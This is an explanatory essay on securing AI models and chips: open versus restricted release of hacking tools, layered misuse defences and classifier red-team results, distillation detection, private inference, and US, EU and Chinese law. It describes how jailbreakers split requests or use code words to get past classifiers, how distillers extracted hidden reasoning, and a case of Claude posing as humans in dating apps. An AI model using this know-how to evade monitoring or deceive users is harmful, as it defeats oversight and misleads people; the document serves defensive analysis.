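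Bugs can remain in whatever the proof leaves out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, fuzzed a different version of zlib, verified with the proof language Lean. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the verified code. They found two bugs outside the proof, including a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

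OSS-Fuzz tests only open-source software, so the October project does not cover Nvidia's firmware or CUDA, which are closed-source. Chip security code should otherwise suit the method. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, by astrangeattractor, describes the lower-risk projects as widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and a licence check or the code that signs an attestation report could be far shorter.

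Someone would still have to write down the right properties to prove, such as "no licence works twice" or "the private key never appears in the output". Even a perfect proof about the code would not have stopped TEE.fail, which did not rely on a software bug. It also would not stop a voltage glitch that makes the chip skip an instruction, unless the proof's model of the machine included such glitches.

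### Open release or restricted access

Attackers can use any tool that helps defenders find weaknesses. Microsoft acknowledges this in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) about the PyRIT framework, which can use an uncensored model to jailbreak another model automatically. The company released PyRIT anyway so that other organisations could find flaws in their own systems.

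Nasr and colleagues make a similar case for publishing attack methods. They accept that people could misuse their methods, but argue that without capable public tools, developers will deploy defences that only appear to work. Their results support this, since developers had published, and in some cases deployed, defences that failed under proper testing. Experience with fuzzers also favours openness. In an online discussion of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the creator of afl-fuzz said he could have called his tool too dangerous to share. Fuzzers went on to find tens of thousands of bugs in important software.

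The argument for restricting the newest models is that they can do much more. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a skilled person then has to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means taking full control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. A criminal with Mythos Preview would therefore need much less skill to produce a working attack.

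Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month, according to Hill's *Claude found 10,000 critical bugs in a month*, and fixing them became the bottleneck. Anthropic also has outside security firms check bugs that Claude finds in open-source software before reporting them. Even so, the volunteers and companies who maintain that software now receive more reports than before, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

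Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they use it to fix vulnerabilities. The restriction is also hard to maintain. Contractors have already accessed Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic also says it never specifically trained the model to hack. The ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, so other developers can expect it in their own models as these improve.

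The case for open release is strongest for scanners such as garak, which mostly collect attacks that are already public. Withholding them would leave small developers without a basic test and barely hinder attackers. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws gives attackers a new capability, so a period of restricted access makes more sense. How long that period should last depends on how quickly people can install the fixes. Some chips may never be fixed, because a flaw in the first code a chip runs can be permanent, as it was on the Xbox One.

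## Controlling access and detecting misuse while a model is in service

After a model is released, attackers find ways to misuse it that earlier testing missed. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can still check who is using it, block requests and close accounts. It cannot do any of this when an open-weight model runs on someone else's machine.

### One request, from login to suspension

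Suppose someone opens an account with a leading developer and asks the model for help making a chemical weapon. Developers arrange their defences differently, but the request could meet seven of them:

1. When the person signs up, the developer checks the payment card, the country and sometimes an identity document. This can keep out a known criminal before the first request.
2. At login, the person proves that the account is theirs, ideally with a security key, a small device that signs a fresh random number. The signature works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. This stops a thief from taking over the account of a customer who has already passed the first check.
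3. A misuse classifier reads the request and blocks an openly harmful one before the model answers.
4. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to. Its refusals can cover many more subjects than a classifier built for one kind of danger.
5. A classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. This catches a request that looked harmless but led to a harmful answer.
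6. Later, software and investigators look for patterns across many conversations and accounts. They can find schemes in which every single request looks innocent.
7. The developer suspends the account, so the person cannot keep trying new wordings.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that got past several of these checks. In one, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 fictional people in chats with at least 25,000 real users. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single chat revealed the deception, so only a review across conversations was likely to find it.

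A security key protects a person's login but not an API key, the password-like string that a company's software uses to send requests. Extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters group stole API keys from companies they had broken into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Checking the account holder's identity also fails if the account holder resells access. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block the work, which focused on weakening the virus. The account itself was suspicious because it used a random email address created shortly before use and logged in through the same proxies as a network that Anthropic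 had already banned.

### How well classifiers work

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on misuse classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first design, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

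Attackers got past this design by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or having the model answer in code words. Such disguises also make the model less useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

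Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This made code words easier to spot, but the classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As the model writes, the probe multiplies the model's internal numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a danger score. On a model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The team trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not trigger it.

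Paid attackers tested each design by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack is serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious attacks found | Attackers' queries | Customers' requests refused | Added computing (old pair = 100) |
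|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, then an expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. Anthropic reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Refusals fell by about a third in a like-for-like comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, but it measures that against the original refusal rate of 0.38%, and the old pair of classifiers refused only 0.073% in the newer comparison.

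The evidence that the final version is harder to break is also weak, because it rests on a single success in 198,000 queries. If the final version were no stronger than the design before it, the attackers would have found about 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. If it were only as good as the old pair, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

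No participant found a single method that got answers to all eight questions under either of the last two designs. However, according to a footnote, experts outside the paid programme did find such methods against the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Government testers in Britain and the United States and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues do not say whose attacks succeeded. Almost all of these figures come from the company that built the classifiers.

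### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Ten million requests would contain 100 harmful ones, which would give

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

With about 100 false alarms for each true one, a flagged request has only a 1% chance of being harmful. Catching every harmful request would add one true alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false ones.

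A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If it examined only the 10,099 requests that the first check flagged, caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about 94 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to read them all. However, six harmful requests would get through instead of one.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two classifiers trained on similar data often misjudge the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of the probe and a separate classifier than between the scores of two separate classifiers. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked best.

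During a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, ten million exchanges would lead to 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the ten million exchanges were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be of harmless ones.

Developers need stronger evidence, such as repeated flags or a person's review, to suspend a customer than to refuse a request. A mistaken suspension may cut a company off from a service it depends on, whereas a customer can rephrase a question that was wrongly refused.

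### Detecting distillation

A misuse classifier that looks for dangerous subjects will miss most distillation, because the requests are usually about programming, data analysis or reasoning. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the harvested answers contain little about those subjects. A model trained on Claude's answers does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

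Distillation is easier to detect across many requests than in single ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis. The prompt is unremarkable on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts can suggest distillation. The accounts may also share payment methods or send requests in sync. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person could produce.

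Limits on each account would not be enough. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

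Many of these accounts belonged to resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Closing one account does little against such a network, because the reseller opens another.

In a letter to two senators, Anthropic said Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). By September, Anthropic had counted more than five times as many exchanges for May to July. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the September figures. The last column converts them to daily averages because they cover periods of different lengths.

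| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

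Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the news agency. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report for the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

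Distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that the method is legitimate in itself. Its allegation is that companies used fake accounts and stolen keys to get round a ban. Outsiders cannot check the attribution, which rests largely on network addresses and account data that Anthropic has not published. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls. A RAND researcher quoted in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that the February announcement coincided with a debate over chip exports.

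### Making copied answers less useful

Distillers want the reasoning a model writes before its answer even more than the answer. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of this reasoning. In its tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. These figures come from *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

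One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the hidden reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has responded in three ways:

- On recent models, new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier conversation around a stored piece of reasoning, which was a common way to extract it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applies this to all API accounts.
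- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests.
- Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since September 24 they have had to pay for many of the blocked requests. Testing thousands of techniques therefore costs more.

Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. The company told Reuters that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can only measure the distillation it detects, so these figures would overstate the drop if distillers have learned to evade detection. Distillers can also still train on summaries, which gave most of the benefit in Anthropic's test, or switch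 to another developer's model.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful as training data. This is riskier than blocking the suspects, because a customer suspected by mistake can complain about a refusal but might never learn that the answers were altered.

Blocking distillers also costs a developer revenue, because they are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of business. A developer that needs the income more, or cares less about copying, has a reason to let them continue.

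### Identity checks for rented computing

Someone who cannot get an account with a developer can rent chips from a cloud company and run another model there. The cloud company may never see the prompts, so it has to rely on knowing its customers, as banks must under "know your customer" rules. Ansari describes a version of these rules for computing in which the provider checks who ultimately owns a customer company, who runs it and what it wants the chips for.

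A US executive order of October 2023 required such checks for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New US rules on remote access to chips have since revived the question of who may rent them. Ansari considers the checks technically simple for a single provider but harder to coordinate among several.

Ansari also summarises a proposal by Egan and Heim for each provider to add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's code. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second in practice, which makes the limit about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the first warning came at a quarter of the limit, a customer who split a job that reached the limit equally among ten providers would use a tenth of it at each and trigger no warning.

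Sharing customer totals would close that gap, but the providers are competitors and may be in different countries. The gap matters less for training a very large model, because chips in different clouds exchange data slowly. A fraudster or hacker is more likely to need many running copies of a finished model, and that work is easy to divide among providers.

### Stronger abilities for vetted users

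Some requests are harmful from one person and useful from another. A security engineer may need working attack code to check that a patch has fixed a vulnerability, and a criminal could use the same code to break in. Developers have therefore begun to relax their classifiers for customers they have vetted.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits a published flaw and offers defensive help instead. For a vetted user, it writes the program and a vulnerable test server. It still refuses to try the attack on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group, does it. OpenAI says it still blocks vetted users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

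That last rule is hard to enforce because the model cannot easily identify a website's owner. OpenAI says that before it can widen access, it needs more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Its page for businesses, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

A vetted account is valuable to thieves. Since September 1, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a physical security key or go back to ordinary access, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* reports that OpenAI's stricter login setting also removes passwords and account recovery by email or text message. These measures make it difficult to steal an account remotely,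 but they do not stop a member from lending out the key or passing on the model's answers.

Vetting users may matter even more in biology. Anthropic describes two researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes. The work could also have produced new poisons. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of it through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic eventually banned both accounts because the researchers were in countries it does not serve. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably judge an expert's intent, and that the strongest biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

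Under such programmes, access depends on the applicant's institution rather than on the individual request. A university biosafety office can vouch for a researcher, but an independent scientist or a small laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to gain access. A government laboratory with a secret weapons programme could also present excellent credentials.

### Privacy against monitoring

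This monitoring lets the developer read what customers write, including medical questions and trade secrets. Some business customers get "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store their conversations. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators cannot search past conversations for patterns of misuse. Anthropic says that state-linked researchers evaded its controls partly by abusing this option. OpenAI has said it may restrict these customers' access to its more permissive hacking models, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

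Private inference runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypts prompts and answers on the way in and out. If the protection holds, the provider can't read the conversation, and neither can a hacker who breaks into the provider's other systems or a court that orders it to hand over its records. But this also prevents classifiers outside the TEE from checking the conversation for misuse.

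The provider can still see who is paying, when requests arrive and roughly how long they are. It could therefore detect some signs of distillation, such as shared payment methods and new accounts running at full capacity, but it could not see the repeated prompts that distinguish a distiller from a busy company.

The proposed solution is to run the classifier inside the TEE as well. The attestation report would then cover the model, the classifier and the program that decides what data may leave the TEE. A customer could confirm that this program never sends out the text, and the provider could confirm that the classifier was running. The classifier could block a request without reporting it to anyone outside.

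Suspending an account requires an alert, which could contain just an account number and a category such as "biological weapons". The program might send it only after the classifier has flagged several requests. Suppose an honest customer sends 1,000 requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them at random, or one a month on average. If the program sent an alert after five flags in a month, it would report about 0.4% of such customers each month. If it waited for ten, it would report about 1 in 9 million.

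In practice, however, mistaken flags tend to fall on the same users. A toxicologist who asks about poisons all day could reach ten flags in a week. Normally an investigator would read the conversations and see that they were innocent, but here nobody can read them. The provider could ask the toxicologist to reveal the conversations, which gives up the privacy, or vet the toxicologist in advance.

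It is also unclear who should be able to inspect the classifier. Attackers can practise against a copy of a public classifier on their own machines until something gets through, but customers cannot tell whether a secret one also flags political dissent. An independent auditor could examine the classifier and publish its fingerprint, so that anyone could check that the server runs the audited version. Customers would have to trust the auditor, who would have to examine every update.

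Patterns across accounts are even harder to detect. Finding the dating apps or a distillation network meant comparing conversations from many customers. A TEE could do that only if it kept a protected store of those conversations. That store would be an attractive target for attackers, and keeping it would break the promise to delete the conversations.

The provider also owns the servers, so it could forge their attestation with a physical attack like TEE.fail. Private inference therefore protects customers much less against a provider that attacks its own machines, whether by choice or on a government's orders, than against outside hackers.

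## What the law requires in the United States, the European Union and China

The law may require one of these checks, forbid it or restrict the data it produces, depending on where a company, its chips and its customers are. US law mainly restricts where AI chips go and who may rent them. EU law covers the security of models and connected products, and the handling of personal data. Chinese law lets the state vet foreign technology in important industries and control which data leaves the country.

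### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced AI chips after they leave the United States. The first House bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every such chip before export. Licence holders would have had to report credible signs that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The department would also have had to study stronger measures, including checks on what a chip is computing and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, possibly including an off-switch.

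The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act with later deadlines in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines in the two versions and calculates that stronger measures might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the measure as an addition to the annual defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), accepts three methods and lets the Commerce Department approve others:

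- **Inspections.** Someone periodically audits or counts the chips at the approved site.
- **Attestations.** A company periodically confirms that all its chips are accounted for. This is a statement by people, unlike the remote attestation that a chip signs. The company must be American, a subsidiary of an American company, or one that the department considers reliable.
- **Pings.** A trusted landmark server times the chip's replies.

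The department could require different methods in different regions. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could prepare.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first tracking requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the method must show | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | The same |
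| Duty to report problems | Compulsory | Compulsory | Up to the department |
| Deadline for the study of stronger measures | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Stronger measures that the study supports | Compulsory | Up to the department | Up to the department |

Under the June text, the department would have 210 days to recommend methods to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. It could waive the requirements if they put American chipmakers at too great a disadvantage against foreign rivals and it had not solved the problem using its other export powers.

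The same text does not direct the department to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The department therefore could not cite the Act as an order to impose operating licences like Petrie's, but the clause does not stop it from using other powers, or stop a chipmaker from adding a kill switch voluntarily. Nor does the text direct the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. A firmware update for pings fits these limits, but requiring a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor would need a separate legal basis.

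By July, Senate leaders reportedly planned to add the Act to their version of the defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

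A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on December 8. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. A former White House official told them that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking rules are likely to become law. If the final bill keeps the June deadlines and the president signs it in December, companies may not have to comply until the end of 2027.

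### The rule on renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally rent one in another country. BIS, the US export-control agency, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing and repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley gives this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

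The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026, with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, to get a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore covered.

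The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Whoever makes the transfer, possibly the data centre's owner or operator, then needs the licence. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS will decide each application individually.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For most AI chips, the unit is calculated as

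total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. A B200 scores about 36,000. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

At a practical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a leading model on rented chips. It does much less to stop someone from running a stolen or open-weight model, because one server with eight B200s can hold a trillion-parameter model, and the threshold allows 41 such servers.

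The rule counts data centres together if they share resources and balance their workloads, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among them. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't help either, because this rule, unlike many US export rules, has no exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what a social media user sees next. That exemption will be hard to police, since recommender systems are also neural networks that companies train on AI chips. A data centre would have to rely on the customer's word or on workload classifiers, and nobody has shown that these classifiers can reliably identify recommender systems when the customer is trying to disguise the workload.

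The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS chose these countries because of a high risk of smuggling. Companies based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or require more licences for exports to them.

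American companies can still sell some less advanced chips to China under licence. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits those sales to half the volume the seller ships to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment.

The November rule also removes an export classification for certain model weights. The Biden administration created the classification in January 2025 as part of a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. US export law therefore restricts the chips that run a model far more tightly than the model itself.

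### EU duties on models, chips and personal data

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

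A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains what adequate security involves. Developers that sign it name the attackers they defend against, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. They keep a register of every device and place that stores the weights, encrypt stored copies and, where appropriate, use confidential computing with remote attestation. Developers can choose other measures that achieve the same aims. They have five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

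These security commitments end when a developer publishes the weights, and they do not cover models less capable than one anyone can already download. The code therefore protects closed models from theft but does not stop developers from releasing models openly. It also does not require location checks, operating licences or any other limit built into a chip.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. Most of its duties start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect them against unauthorised access, limit data collection to what the products need, and normally supply security updates for at least five years. The Act requires stricter assessment for tamper-resistant processors than for ordinary ones.

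Reporting duties began in September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send a first warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller report.

The Act doesn't ban remote off-switches, but it would affect their design. If a chipmaker designed a licence server that its chips needed to work, the server would probably count as part of the product and have to meet the same security requirements. A server that a foreign regulator designed and ran might fall outside the Act, even though its failure could stop the same chips.

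Data-protection law restricts the checks used to prevent misuse. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process information about an identifiable person. Login records and prompts often reveal such information, and internet addresses can too, while a chip's serial number and temperature usually do not. Distillation detection and identity checks are therefore more sensitive than counting chips.

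Under the GDPR, companies can often justify security monitoring as a legitimate interest, provided they collect no more data than they need and weigh that interest against people's rights. They cannot rely on a duty under American law as their legal basis, because only legal obligations under EU or member-state law count. Stricter rules apply if an identity check uses face recognition to match a selfie to a passport, and the company will usually need the person's explicit consent.

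### China's controls on technology and data

Operators of critical infrastructure in China, such as power grids, telecoms networks and banks, must apply for a cybersecurity review before buying technology that could affect national security. The reviewers consider whether the product could let someone illegally control or disrupt the infrastructure, and whether politics could interrupt the product's supply. In 2023, products from the American memory-chip maker Micron failed the review, and the reviewers told operators to stop buying them.

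The review rules, revised in 2022, also require the buyer to get the supplier to promise two things. The supplier must not use its position to illegally collect users' data or control their equipment, and it must not cut off supplies or necessary support without good reason. A supplier would find it hard to promise this for a chip that stops working when an American regulator withholds its licence.

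China's Cryptography Law regulates commercial encryption products separately from those that protect state secrets. Some commercial products need an import licence, and the list published in 2020 includes cipher machines and encryption cards, which would probably cover many hardware security modules. An ordinary AI chip with built-in encryption does not obviously fit the list, but a separate sealed security module might. The law forbids officials from demanding source code from encryption companies but does not stop them from testing products.

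Sending data abroad can also require approval. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment to export "important data", or ordinary personal data on more than a million people in a year. A company outside critical infrastructure that exports such personal data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year needs no special procedure. Between those two figures, it can use a standard contract or a certificate. Location reports from a few servers would probably not trigger these requirements unless the authorities had classified the site's data as important.

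The Data Security Law is stricter when the recipient is a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. Organisations in China may not give such a body any data stored in the country without government approval, however harmless the data is. A Chinese company with nothing to hide could therefore break the law by giving its chip records to an American inspector without approval.

China's AI standards deal mainly with the text generated by AI services offered to the public. A standard in force since November 2025 builds on a 2024 technical document, under which developers were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The service had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and could refuse no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, so these figures are weak evidence of whether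 a model would help with a cyberattack.

In China, a government-backed safety framework from September 2025 covers weapons, loss of control and misuse of open-weight models, but it is only guidance. An amendment to the country's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks without specifying how.

### Export rules that affect security tools

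Many security products use encryption, which governments long treated as a military technology. Most large Western economies still control its export under the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common control lists. China is not a member. The controls start at key lengths far shorter than any modern product uses. US exceptions cover most commercial products, though BIS has to review some products first.

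A chipmaker can't use these exceptions to avoid the chip controls, even if its product is also a security device. BIS has a separate category for encryption products that contain advanced AI chips, and the November rule covers that category.

Since 2013 the Wassenaar lists have also covered products that create, deliver or command "intrusion software", but not the software itself. Intrusion software evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections to take or change data or run outside instructions. Security researchers complained that the controls could stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

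A prompt scanner such as garak probably falls outside this definition, and published open-source software is generally exempt anyway. An AI agent that finds an unknown flaw in a browser and builds a working attack is much closer to the tools the lists control. Under US rules, selling such a tool to a private company in China would usually require a licence, unless the purpose was to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

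It is less clear whether a developer needs a licence to let foreign customers use a hacking model over the internet. According to Wiley's history of the rules, BIS did not treat remote use of hosted commercial software as an export if the customer could not download the software and received no code or controlled technology. But a model such as GPT-5.5-Cyber can write attack code and send it to a customer abroad. Whether the developer needs a licence could then depend on what the model writes, which the developer does not know in advance.

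China restricts not only tools but also information about security flaws. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. People who find a flaw may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations, except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in an Nvidia GPU could tell Nvidia but not a university in Munich. If attackers were already using that flaw, Nvidia might have to notify both European and Chinese authorities before it had a fix.

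### One data centre under four countries' laws

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre with 2,000 American-designed B200s, all installed by mid-2026. A German insurer rents 200 of them for a chatbot that handles claims. A Singapore firm whose parent is in Shenzhen rents 400 to train a model. Those 400 chips have a combined score of 14.4 million (400 × 36,000), which is above the American threshold.

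| Who may ask | What they may demand | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Who ultimately owns the Singapore firm, how much computing it rents and for what; under the Chip Security Act, each chip's location and user | It has no police powers in Malaysia, but it can refuse future chips |
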